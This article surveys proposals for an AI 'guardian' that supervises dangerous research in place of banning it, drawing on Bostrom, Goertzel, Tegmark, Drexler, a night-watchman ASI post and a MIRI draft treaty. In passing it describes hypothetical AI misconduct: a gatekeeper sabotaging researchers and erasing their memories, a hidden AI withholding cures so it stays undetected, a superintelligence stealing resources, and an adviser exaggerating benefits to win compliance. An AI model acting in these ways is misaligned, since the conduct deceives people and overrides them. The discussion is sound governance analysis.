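# Supervised research and controlled release under an AI guardian, as alternatives to freezing dangerous technology

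## What is an AI guardian, and why seek an alternative to a freeze?

An AI guardian is a hypothetical AI powerful enough to stop anyone from developing or using technologies it judges catastrophic. The term also implies that the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what people would want it to pursue. Nobody knows whether such a system could be built. The idea comes from writers on the long-term future who worry that some inventions may be too destructive and too easy to use for ordinary laws and police to contain.

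A guardian could protect people from such inventions by imposing a freeze, which is a ban on all research in a dangerous field, with no licensed exceptions. But a guardian strong enough to enforce one freeze could enforce many, and enough of them might end technological progress. A middle course would let dangerous research continue under the guardian's control, with the guardian deciding what leaves the laboratory.

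### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument that civilization may need this kind of protection. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom credits luck for the fact that humanity has not drawn one yet, since people cannot put a ball back once it is out.

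His main illustration is the atomic bomb. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have followed if the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a bomb could be made from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. To persuade his colleagues to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the United States government had then banned nuclear physics everywhere outside its own high-security facilities, students shut out of the field would have guessed the reason, careless employees would have talked, and scientists in other countries would have made the discovery themselves. Once the method was out, people would have started destroying cities, because any large population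 includes a few who are willing to do so.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the general form of this story. If technological development continues, Bostrom proposes, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something gravely illegal.
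- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would wreck civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable, on present evidence, to be confident that it is false.

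Bostrom describes other kinds of black ball besides cheap weapons. Some technologies would give powerful states a strong incentive to strike first. Others would tempt millions of people into small harmful acts that add up to ruin, as in a much worse version of global warming. A technology might also have a hidden danger that causes a disaster by accident. This last possibility matters a good deal for any scheme that lets research continue, because the experiment itself may cause the disaster before anyone misuses the result.

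Bostrom argues that stabilizing a vulnerable world in general would require extremely effective preventive policing by states and strong global governance. In his sketch of intensive policing, everyone wears cameras and microphones, AI programs sort the recordings, and human officers decide what to do. A guardian would go further and provide both the policing and the governance in a single system. The vulnerable world hypothesis is therefore a natural argument for a guardian, provided one accepts that human institutions could not fill the gaps themselves.

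### Why not simply stop?

Bostrom rejects a general halt to technological development as a way to avoid drawing a black ball. He uses "technology" broadly, to include scientific ideas and ways of organizing people as well as machines, so a complete halt would require ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He thinks this is hardly realistic. Even if it were achieved, he argues, it would do enough harm to be an existential catastrophe in its own right, which he calls permanent stagnation.

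Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" to mean either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or permanent, severe damage to its potential, so permanent stagnation can qualify even if nobody dies. Stagnation is a lasting fall in the rate at which people gain useful knowledge and technology, and it is permanent if the rate never recovers. A civilization in that state might be peaceful and even comfortable, but it would keep whatever diseases it had not yet learned to cure and would never achieve the better futures it could have had. How bad this is depends on how much weight one gives to people and achievements that do not exist yet. A reader who cares mostly about people now alive can reasonably see permanent stagnation as a serious loss and still think extinction far worse.

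Bostrom's practical objection to a general halt is that no government can stop invention everywhere. An AI guardian might be able to, so a well-meaning system could bring about permanent stagnation. That would leave only his other objection, that a halt would sacrifice too much.

None of this is an argument against narrow bans. Bostrom thinks it sensible to discourage research into laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could produce weapons material with less energy or in a smaller plant. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that risk. His broader principle, differential technological development, is to slow dangerous technologies relative to the ones that protect against them. The world would lose very little from a freeze on laser enrichment alone, and a guardian that imposed a handful of such freezes would leave most of science untouched.

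A freeze gives up more when useful discoveries are hard to separate from dangerous ones. Bostrom compares discoveries to balls drawn from an urn, and suggests picturing elastic bands between some of them, so that pulling out one drags others with it. A guardian that lets no one touch a dangerous ball therefore also leaves the balls attached to it in the urn, and nobody can say beforehand how much would be lost.

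A freeze may also have to last forever if it forbids the research that would make it unnecessary. According to Bostrom, a vulnerability can close. The period of danger from easily made nuclear bombs would end if people found an affordable way to keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if technology regressed so far that nobody could make the bombs. Research on defences is therefore one of the few ways out, and it often requires some study of the threat. But Bostrom also notes that for some weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, no adequate defence may be possible. Supervised work on defences against those weapons would add risk without ever ending the ban.

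Bostrom's policy suggestions lie between a ban and no restrictions. He mentions background checks for staff in some biology laboratories and licence requirements for amateurs. He also suggests that a small number of closely monitored firms could synthesize DNA as a service, so customers wouldn't need to own the machines. He presents these as partial protection against a limited set of dangers. They are measures for human governments, but a guardian could enforce similar measures far better.

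### Goertzel's AI Nanny

An earlier proposal gives a guardian something like a specification. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, imagined a system somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above them as they are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control of a very large number of robots. Its purpose would be to hold off the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence improves itself far beyond human understanding, until people had worked out how to make it go well. Goertzel listed seven goals for it:

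- a strong inhibition against changing its own goals;
- a strong inhibition against rapidly altering its own intelligence;
- a duty to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- a duty to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods such as food, water and housing;
- a duty to stop anyone from developing a technology that could keep it from achieving the rest of its goals;
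- a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- a duty to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals.

Only the fifth goal bans any technology, and it covers only technologies that threaten the Nanny's mission. These would include an engineered plague as well as a rival AI, since a plague would undo the work against disease and death. The ban would still allow a great deal of research. The duty to abolish disease and scarcity more or less requires research, whether people do it or the Nanny does.

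Goertzel said explicitly that he did not want progress to end. His argument has five premises. Four are factual: people cannot halt the advance of technology, destruction keeps getting easier, human monitoring will increasingly fall short, and a Nanny would be easier to build than an AI that would reliably produce a good Singularity. The fifth is a value judgement, that a permanent or very long constraint on new technologies is undesirable. He expected people to spend the 200 years on research and development under the Nanny's protection, and to know far better by the end what was possible.

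Goertzel also thought the Nanny could restrict technology more selectively than governments can. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had proposed that humanity give up only certain dangerous technologies. Goertzel doubted that this could work without a Nanny to enforce it, since regulators are slow and the means of destruction keep spreading. If he is right, a guardian could permit more research than a human regulator safely could, because it could control part of a field without banning all of it.

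The proposal is weaker on the permitted research, for which Goertzel gives no rules. People are supposed to use the waiting time to learn how to create a friendly AI much more intelligent than the Nanny, but such an AI is also the thing most likely to threaten the Nanny's control before the handover. The Nanny would have to let people study the technology while preventing them from building it too soon, which amounts to supervised research.

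The handover after 200 years has problems too, and Goertzel calls the figure somewhat arbitrary. If people solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which he accepts because life under the Nanny would be pleasant. If they had not solved it after 200, they could relaunch the Nanny for another couple of centuries or give it a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. Repeated relaunches would eventually amount to the very long constraint that his fifth premise rejects. A condition tied to what people have learned looks better than a date, though someone would have to define it.

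Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, covers Nanny designs meant to delay the Singularity or prevent it forever, and treats the Nanny as a possible reason the Singularity might never happen. Others doubt that a trustworthy Nanny would be easier to build than a friendly AI. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* cites a suggestion by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems of making any AI friendly.

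### Tegmark's gatekeeper

In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) describes a guardian with a much narrower job, which he calls a gatekeeper. It is a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and its one goal is to interfere as little as necessary to prevent the creation of another superintelligence. It would watch for attempts using the least intrusive surveillance possible. It might begin by spreading ideas about the value of human self-determination. If researchers persisted, it would discourage them, then distract them, and if necessary sabotage their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of their findings.

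In principle, the gatekeeper is the lightest of restrictions, because it freezes only superintelligence and leaves everything else free. Yet in the table that summarizes his scenarios, Tegmark writes that under the gatekeeper "technological progress is forever stymied". In his discussion of the scenario, he more carefully presents this as a claim that critics could make, and gives the example of space. If spreading life through the cosmos turns out to need the help of superintelligence, the gatekeeper might leave humanity trapped in the Solar System. This version is easier to defend, because slightly subhuman robots and human-machine cyborgs exist in this world, and nothing in the gatekeeper's goal stops people from curing diseases or inventing better engines. Whether progress eventually stalls depends on how much of the remaining technology requires minds above the permitted level. Nobody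 knows how much does, so nobody can say whether the ban would prevent a little further progress or nearly all of it.

The gatekeeper also falls short as a protector. Tegmark notes that it would not try to stop people from causing great suffering, or even from going extinct, as long as they built no rival. It would therefore let someone release a plague. He likens Goertzel's Nanny to a different scenario, the "protector god", in which an AI secretly looks after human happiness and knows far more than it shares. It might pass on ideas for beneficial technologies while people sleep, and it might hold human technology back so that its own stays far enough ahead to escape detection. This scenario is an early description of a guardian that rations knowledge, but the AI does so partly to stay hidden, which is a poor reason to withhold a cure from sick people.

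### The choices compared

These proposals leave four policies to compare. The design of new viruses, which might yield treatments as well as weapons, illustrates how the policies differ.

Without a guardian, governments continue to license and inspect what they can, rules vary from country to country, and a determined group may evade oversight. Under a freeze, nobody designs viruses for any purpose, which prevents treatments as well as weapons.

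In supervised research, dangerous work continues with the guardian's permission and under its conditions. The guardian might license a named group to do specified research, and might require the group to work in a sandbox, a physical or digital setting built to contain failures. The guardian might also do the work itself and keep people out of the laboratory.

Under controlled release, the guardian decides which research results leave supervision, in what form, to whom and when. It could publish a treatment but withhold the method behind it. It could also use staged release, giving the treatment to a few hospitals first and to more if no serious harm appears.

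Supervised research and controlled release would usually go together, but a guardian could do either alone. It could license a great deal of research and publish none of it, so knowledge would accumulate that hardly anyone could use. Or it could forbid all new research and gradually release results that already existed when it took charge.

The comparison at first makes the generous assumption that the guardian is aligned and far more capable than people at judging danger and enforcing its decisions. It does so because an untrustworthy guardian would be a disaster under any of these policies, and the choice between them would hardly matter. Whether the assumption is justified is discussed later.

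Even under this assumption, the guardian would not know every result in advance. In 1954 the United States tested a new thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, which its scientists had calculated would yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that only one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would contribute to the reaction. Both did, as Bostrom recounts, and the yield was 15 megatons. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A guardian would presumably calculate much better than those scientists did, but it might still have to run some experiments.

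## What forms could supervised research take?

A guardian that allows dangerous research to continue has to decide who does it. People could work under licence in their own laboratories, or together in a sandbox. The guardian could do the research itself and hand over the results, or it could let people work on anything below a certain level of danger and raise that level over time. All four designs are hypothetical, and they would require different things of the guardian.

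### An example: vaccines that spread by themselves

A self-spreading vaccine is a mild virus that scientists have altered so that it spreads from animal to animal and protects the animals it infects, whereas an ordinary vaccine protects only the animal that receives it. Research on self-spreading vaccines is a good test of the four designs because it might bring benefits and scientists already disagree about whether anyone should do it.

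The appeal is greatest for wild animals, which are hard to vaccinate one at a time. Griffiths, Meza and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the disruption of rabies circulation in vampire bat populations*, simulated the spread of a future vaccine of this kind among vampire bats, an important source of rabies in Latin America. The simulated vaccine reached a large share of the bats and kept rabies down for a long time. *A little goes a long way* concedes that such vaccines may never be safe enough for people, but argues that even a weakly spreading one could help campaigns against raccoon rabies in the United States, where the current oral vaccines often reach too few animals to stop the disease.

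Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and her colleagues warned in *Science* that research on self-spreading viruses could have irreversible consequences for wildlife and people, according to the university's *Greater controls are needed to tackle potential risks from lab-made 'self-spreading' viruses* (2022). Lentzos said it was "far from clear that the anticipated benefits outweigh the very clear risks". As AAAS's *Is risky research eroding norms over release of self-spreading viruses?* explains, virologists have generally held for decades that such viruses are too unpredictable to use safely outside contained facilities. Lentzos and her colleagues believe that this norm is eroding.

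Self-spreading vaccines are also hard to release in stages. A guardian could give most new medicines to a few patients and stop if they fell ill, but a vaccine that spreads may not stay in the group that first received it, so the guardian might be unable to halt the release after the first stage.

### People research under licence

A licence might set conditions on staff, equipment and reporting, and specify the kinds of result that would require the group to stop. People do the research in their own laboratories and see their own results. The guardian also sees all the work and results, and the licence specifies who else may know about them.

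To supervise research, the guardian must be able to judge proposals, watch the work and step in quickly if a group breaks the terms. It has to understand what great scientists are proposing, but it doesn't have to be a great scientist itself. It also has to keep watching after a project ends, because researchers remember what they learned. Someone who leaves a licensed laboratory after ten years could repeat much of its work in an unlicensed one.

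In the vaccine case, simulations like those of Griffiths and colleagues might need a light licence from the guardian or none at all. Laboratory work on altered viruses would need a strict one, and release into the wild would be a separate decision. The guardian could also refuse a project if a safer method would achieve the same goal. *Rabies in a postpandemic world* compares self-spreading vaccines with a well-funded and coordinated use of existing vaccines and veterinary methods. It also raises the difficulty that a self-spreading vaccine has to spread well enough to work, yet regulators and the public have to regard it as controllable. A team that wanted to fight rabies might therefore get a licence to improve an ordinary vaccine, but not to develop one that spreads.

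Publication is harder to license than laboratory work. In their study of open science and biosecurity, Smith and Sandbrink argue that open code, data and materials may increase the risk of someone releasing an enhanced pathogen. They are concerned about a dangerous subset of biology, and want solutions that still let science advance. A licence could do the same by letting a team publish what it learned about bats while keeping its laboratory methods private.

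But other licensed teams couldn't see those methods either, so they might repeat the same experiments, and perhaps the same accidents. Scientists make much of their progress by building on one another's work, and a system of separate licences would often prevent that.

### People research inside a sandbox

A sandbox could restore sharing between research groups. Many groups would work in one confined setting and share everything inside it, but nothing would leave without the guardian's approval. The setting might be a single site, a closed network of laboratories, or a sealed computer system for work that needs no physical experiments. A biologist could read a colleague's unreleased paper and use it the next day, much as scientists do now, though neither could publish it outside without approval.

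The guardian's main task here is to control a border, stopping organisms, materials, data and ideas from getting out. Since a failure would stay inside, the guardian could allow vague or eccentric projects that it would never license elsewhere.

Ideas are the hardest to contain, because researchers will eventually want to leave and will take what they know with them. The guardian could require them to live inside the sandbox for years, or keep them under surveillance for the rest of their lives. It could erase their memories, as Tegmark imagines his gatekeeper doing, but few scientists would volunteer for work they would later forget. Sharing also makes each leak worse, because someone who leaves a sandbox may know the state of the whole field rather than the single project they would know from a licensed laboratory. The risk that Smith and Sandbrink see in open science therefore also exists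 inside the sandbox, though among far fewer people.

Vaccine researchers could do a lot in a sandbox without learning what they most needed to know. Griffiths and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the virus they considered as a basis for a vaccine moves through natural bat populations. Experiments on captive animals would answer only part of that question, and a sandbox big enough to hold a wild bat population would hardly differ from a release. The research might take decades and produce a vaccine that nobody dared to use. It could still be worthwhile if it led to by-products that were safe to release, such as a better ordinary vaccine or a better rabies test.

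### The guardian does the research

The guardian could instead do the dangerous research itself and give people only products or answers. For example, people could ask for a treatment, and the guardian would supply it without explaining how it found it, so nobody would have to learn the dangerous methods. But the guardian would have to be an excellent scientist and be honest about the limits of its work, because nobody outside could check it.

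Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about AI risk for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how a service roughly like this might work. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, assumes that AI systems can already improve AI rapidly and that nobody understands what goes on inside them. He also assumes that people will use them anyway, because the rewards are so large, and that nobody has fully solved the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent. He wanted to use superintelligent problem-solving without creating a system that knows a great deal about the world and makes long-range plans for it.

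His first step is to separate the ability to learn from the knowledge that a system has acquired. He describes AI improvement as an operation with three inputs:

Improve(AI that does the rewriting, AI to be rewritten, measure of success) → new AI

Drexler proposes to reward small size rather than greater intelligence, the obvious measure of success, provided the new AI can still pass a broad range of tests after suitable teaching. He calls this process distillation. The "MDL" in his title stands for minimum description length, roughly the length of the shortest full specification of the system.

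A system under pressure to be small has no room for facts it could learn later. Distillation would therefore discard vocabulary, for example, which takes up a lot of space and can't be guessed through general intelligence alone. It would also tend to discard plans for acting in the outside world, since specific plans depend on specific facts.

Developers would then teach copies of this nearly empty learner one subject each, and audit what they taught. One copy might learn to design hypersonic aircraft without learning anything about politics or geophysics. The developers could distil the copy again to remove its ability to learn. They could also start it from the same saved state for every task so that, unlike a human virologist, it would remember nothing of earlier ones.

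Drexler combines these specialists into an engineering service. A user describes what she wants, in words and sketches, to a conversational program. A second program turns her description into a formal physical specification and flags requirements that are ambiguous or impossible. Other programs propose designs, test them in simulation and score them. A catalogue stores designs that are new and good, so the service can build on earlier work without learning about anything except engineering. Finally, a program explains the result to the user in terms she can understand.

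Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extends the approach to medical research. A superintelligence whose only task is to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, a danger Drexler takes from an earlier paper by the AI researcher Nate Soares. Drexler would divide the work among many systems with narrower tasks. People would closely oversee funding, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients, and AI tools would help them understand what a complicated proposal would mean in practice.

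He also considers how to stop an AI adviser from manipulating the people it advises. His argument is easier to follow with some notation. Let P(a) be the probability that a client follows the advice, and let V be the value of what happens afterwards. If developers train the adviser to bring about good results, they reward it for a high value of

P(a) × E[V | a] + (1 − P(a)) × E[V | not a]

where E[V | a] is the expected value if the client follows the advice, and E[V | not a] is the expected value otherwise. As long as following the advice is better than ignoring it, the adviser can raise this total by making P(a) larger, for example by exaggerating the benefits. Drexler would reward it for E[V | a] alone. P(a) doesn't appear in that expression, so the adviser would gain nothing by persuasion. He warns that competition for customers could still favour advice that is seductive and wrong. A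 guardian would have no competitors, but then its clients would have no second opinion.

Neither report proposes a guardian. Drexler expects people to keep the big strategic decisions and to choose among options that AI systems suggest. He expects the same for protection against dangerous AI agents, where he suggests "security services", AI systems that could have far greater resources than any attacker. His barriers keep knowledge of the world away from AI systems that nobody trusts, whereas a guardian would keep knowledge of its methods away from people. The same filter between user and specialists could do either job. A guardian could also divide its dangerous research among specialists that forget, so that no single part of it held all the knowledge.

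Drexler acknowledges that someone could assemble safe components into a risky system, and that circuit design and strategic planning lie on the same continuum. He offers the scheme as a direction for research, and a guardian that used it would face the same problems.

A request for a self-spreading rabies vaccine would be awkward for the guardian, because a product can reveal the method behind it. Once the vaccine was spreading among wild animals, any competent laboratory could study it. The guardian would do better to treat the request as a question about how to control rabies in bats. It might supply an ordinary vaccine with a much better means of delivery, or report that existing methods would work if governments spent more on them. It might also investigate self-spreading vaccines and conclude that none was safe enough. People would have to trust that conclusion, and they could end up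 using excellent medicine while understanding very little about why it worked.

### The guardian keeps a ceiling and raises it

A research ceiling is the highest level of a technology that the guardian currently lets anyone else develop. People can work and publish freely up to the ceiling, but only the guardian may work above it. The guardian raises the ceiling as it becomes able to handle more.

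A forum post, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, describes a ceiling of this kind for artificial superintelligence (ASI). It was written by someone who works on aligning AI, after a week of thinking about what people should do with aligned AI. A night-watchman state, an idea popularized by the philosopher Robert Nozick, does little more than protect people from violence and theft. The night-watchman ASI would play a similar role between countries, preventing invasions and large-scale bioterrorism but leaving ordinary crime to national governments.

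The author imagines a world where people have more or less learned to align AI, but the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence and might go to war over it. The two countries could agree to build the night watchman as the main part of a treaty. After that, the biggest threat to its ability to keep the peace would be a rival superintelligence. The night watchman would prevent training runs that might produce one, or audit the rival to make sure it would not do anything the night watchman would try to prevent. An audit might involve extensive oversight of the rival's training.

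A guardian could ban large training runs, which would limit how capable anyone else's AI could be. If it instead audited each AI for how it would behave, a very capable system might pass. People could then do research above the general limit on capability, provided the guardian could tell how such a system would behave.

Countries would probably want stronger AI than the night watchman first allowed. Under the proposal, the night watchman should improve itself, or build more powerful and equally aligned versions of itself, to raise the level of AI that it considers safe. It might earn money in the ordinary economy to pay for this. The limit on AI strength would therefore not be permanent under the proposal.

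Goertzel's AI Nanny has no such mechanism, because it is designed with a strong inhibition against rapidly altering its own intelligence. Goertzel recognized that this would keep the Nanny from becoming dramatically smarter, and accepted that limit for the 200 years before the handover. He thought that keeping an AI's goals intact through radical self-improvement posed very difficult philosophical and technical problems. The night watchman would have to solve those problems again every time it made a major improvement to itself. A rising ceiling allows people more progress than a fixed one, but it depends on the guardian safely making the kind of improvements to itself that Goertzel did not want his Nanny to try.

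The author expects the night watchman to keep the peace easily because it would be by far the most capable AI and would make sure it stayed that way. Even if the ceiling kept rising, everyone else's unaudited systems would then always be well below the night watchman's level. That might still allow enormous progress, and most people would probably prefer it to a fixed ceiling.

The post offers no evidence for its guess that the night watchman could detect bioterrorism without very intrusive surveillance. It leaves open how fast the ceiling should rise, and it only outlines how countries would settle disputes or amend the night watchman's duties. After writing the post, the author learned that Drexler and David Dalrymple had been considering a very similar idea in 2022.

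One reader commented that a global monopoly on violence comes alarmingly close to global authoritarianism. The reader preferred a future that emphasized freedom and faster progress on defensive technologies, but was open to being convinced that several night watchmen could work. Each would have its own jurisdiction, some stricter than others, and people could move to one that suited them. This might work for some kinds of research, but it would work badly for self-spreading vaccines, because a virus released in a permissive jurisdiction could cross into a strict one.

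The post applies the ceiling only to AI. A guardian could try the same thing in biology, but it would have to decide what counts as a higher level. For self-spreading vaccines, it might begin by allowing computer models, then contained laboratory work, then trials on captive animals. It could forbid release into the wild until it could detect and stop an unwanted spread anywhere in the world. By then Lentzos's worry about irreversible consequences would apply much less. But everything below the ceiling would be public, and people who had mastered the permitted work would need to learn little more to take the next step illegally. The guardian would therefore have a growing number of capable people to watch.

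### Which design keeps the most research, and which the most secrecy?

The sandbox would allow the most human research on dangerous subjects. People inside it could study almost anything about self-spreading vaccines short of releasing one, and use everyone else's results. Under licences, they could do only the projects the guardian had approved, often without knowing what other teams had found. A ceiling would be more convenient for the many researchers who never work on dangerous subjects, since they would need no permission. But it would keep everyone out of the dangerous part of a field until the guardian was ready, which might take a few months or a few centuries.

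Having the guardian do the research itself keeps the most dangerous knowledge out of circulation, as long as its products do not reveal the methods. A very low ceiling might keep people equally ignorant, but only by forbidding most of the field. The sandbox is much worse at containing knowledge, because it creates a community of people who know how to do dangerous things. No design can entirely avoid the conflict between letting people do research and limiting what they know, since people learn from the research they do.

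A guardian could use different designs for different technologies. The night-watchman post suggests that separate AI systems, each with its own rules, could handle biological threats and unsafe AI. A rising ceiling seems better suited to AI, where people can at least try to rank systems by capability. For self-spreading vaccines, a sandbox combined with some research by the guardian looks more promising, since the guardian could run any experiments whose methods were too dangerous for people to learn.

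| Design | Who does the research | Who sees the results | What the guardian must be able to do | Self-spreading vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Approved groups of people | The group, the guardian and anyone the licence names | Judge proposals, monitor the work and watch researchers afterwards | Approved teams do contained work; release needs a separate decision |
| Sandbox | People inside a confined setting | Everyone inside | Keep organisms, data and ideas from getting out | Teams share all their results but cannot test the vaccine in the wild |
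| Guardian research | The guardian | The guardian; people get products or answers | Do excellent science and report its limits honestly | People get another way to control rabies, or a reason why there is none |
| Rising ceiling | Anyone below the ceiling; the guardian above it | Everyone below the ceiling; the guardian above it | Enforce the ceiling and safely increase its own abilities | Anyone may do the permitted stages; release waits until the guardian can stop a spread |

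## Can dangerous research be recognised in advance and kept contained?

Under any of these designs, a guardian would have to recognise dangerous research before anyone did it, then keep the research and whatever people learned from it from getting out. Nobody can test a guardian on either task, but people have attempted both, and some of the difficulties they faced would remain for a far more capable mind.

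### Clues in the urn

In Bostrom's original urn metaphor, nobody can predict a ball's colour before drawing it. Licensing would then be pointless, because the guardian could limit the number of draws, but the balls it allowed would be black as often as the ones it refused. Bostrom recognises that differential technological development would make no sense either if nobody could tell dangerous technologies from protective ones beforehand. He therefore gives the balls different textures that correlate somewhat with colour, so a person can feel a ball and get a clue before pulling it out. He also makes the urn more like a tube, since some technologies have to come before others.

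Real research offers clues about how dangerous it might be. A project to make a virus spread faster plainly deserves more scrutiny than one to count bats. Because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, a guardian could also see some dangerous technologies coming several steps ahead and tighten its licences as researchers got closer.

Even with good clues, the guardian will make many errors when the danger is rare. Suppose that one research proposal in 1,000 would lead to a catastrophe, and that the guardian correctly judges 99 per cent of dangerous proposals and 99 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, 100 are catastrophic. The guardian refuses 99 of them and licenses one, which leads to a catastrophe. It also refuses 999 of the 99,900 harmless proposals, about ten for every dangerous one it stops. These numbers are invented, but any test for a rare danger has the same problem.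 A stricter guardian would miss fewer catastrophes but refuse more harmless work, until its policy was close to a freeze.

This favours supervised research, because a guardian with a sandbox can send doubtful projects there and find out more about them. A guardian that can only permit or forbid research has to reject them all.

### A right calculation and a wrong one

Experts can misjudge an experiment even when they know what to worry about. Bostrom illustrates this with two American nuclear tests. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the atomic bomb, realized that a nuclear explosion would produce temperatures never before seen on Earth. He thought this might set off a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or water. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered more calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would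 not ignite. The Trinity test of 1945, the first nuclear explosion, confirmed this.

The yield estimate for Castle Bravo, nine years later, was too low. The scientists had left out a lithium isotope that contributed more energy than the one they had counted, and the true yield was nearly twice the top of their range.

Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation. If a nuclear explosion could have ignited the atmosphere and this had been as easy to overlook as the role of the second isotope, life on Earth would have ended in 1945. A licensing authority would probably not have prevented this, because competent scientists would have supplied the calculations it asked for, and it would have approved both tests.

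Bostrom calls a hidden danger of this kind a Type-0 vulnerability. To exclude disasters caused by recklessness or rivalry, he requires that the people in charge would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the costs. His clearest example is a high-energy physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found the chance negligible. Bostrom accepts that such a disaster would be very surprising, but he thinks it would be far more likely to result from a hidden flaw in the analysis than from extremely bad luck.

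A little arithmetic shows why the flaw matters so much. Let f be the probability that a safety analysis contains a serious flaw. Then

P(disaster) = (1 − f) × P(disaster | sound analysis) + f × P(disaster | flawed analysis)

Suppose physicists put the chance of disaster at one in a billion if their analysis is sound, but one such analysis in 1,000 is seriously flawed, and in those cases the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The total chance is then about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the physicists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. A more precise calculation would hardly change the total, but reaching the same answer by a second, independent method would help much more.

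### Harmless results that are dangerous together

A licensing system naturally looks at projects one at a time, but the danger may come from combining two results that are harmless separately. One team might publish a way to train AI on many small, scattered clusters of computers, and another a way to train the same AI with far less computing. Together, these results could let someone build a dangerous system where no inspector would think to look. Drexler conceded a similar weakness in his AI services proposal.

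The number of ways to combine results grows much faster than the number of results. Among 1,000 published results there are 499,500 pairs and over 166 million sets of three. People could never check them all, though a guardian might check the plausible ones. It would have to do this alone if it kept licensed teams apart, because researchers who can't see one another's work can't notice that their results could be combined.

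The guardian might also have to refuse a project that is harmless and even valuable on its own, because its results would be dangerous in combination with a result published decades ago, which is too late to withhold. The guardian could not give the applicant its real reason without pointing to the earlier result.

### A draft treaty that sorts AI research

The most detailed current attempt to sort research in advance concerns AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until people could do so safely. The team admits that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. The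 treaty relies on governments rather than a guardian, but a guardian would face the same problem of deciding which research to restrict.

The simplest lines concern the amount of computing that goes into training an AI, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train an AI without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval and would work under monitoring.
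- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty would ban all training.

The top line is a research ceiling, and the band below it is gated research, which needs approval. The ceiling is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

FLOP are easy to define but are a poor guide to danger over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better methods. If that continued for five years, 16 chips could do what takes nearly 3,900 of the same chips today. Progress can also jump. The same research estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A limit on computing therefore gradually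 becomes meaningless unless it is paired with a limit on research.

The research rules are harder to write. The treaty would restrict work that materially advances the world towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. It would cover much better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training it outside monitored facilities, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks would stay unrestricted. An international office would sort the restricted work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could do. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. The office could move the boundary as conditions changed, or when researchers asked it to.

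The office would look for generality, the equivalent of texture in Bostrom's metaphor. That seems a sensible clue, since a program that only reads X-rays is unlikely to take over the world. But a faster training method invented for reading X-rays might work just as well on a general-purpose AI. The office would have to decide whether a method would "significantly increase" capabilities before anyone had tried it at scale. The draft agreement allows for mistakes by requiring each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing inadvertent restricted discoveries. A guardian would need a similar system, and would need to treat honest discoverers well, because researchers who expected to lose their careers over an accidental discovery would have a strong reason to hide it.

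### Catching unlicensed research

Even a guardian that sorted research perfectly would have to find the people who never applied for a licence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), by Scher, who also co-wrote the draft, lists 28 candidate mechanisms that governments could use to check whether others were obeying a ban on AI research. He does not claim that all of them are ready or even desirable, and he warns that governments could misuse some for political repression.

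| Aim | Mechanisms | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, sting operations | AI research leaves few physical traces |
| Watch declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, advance registration of plans | Covers only organizations that have declared themselves |
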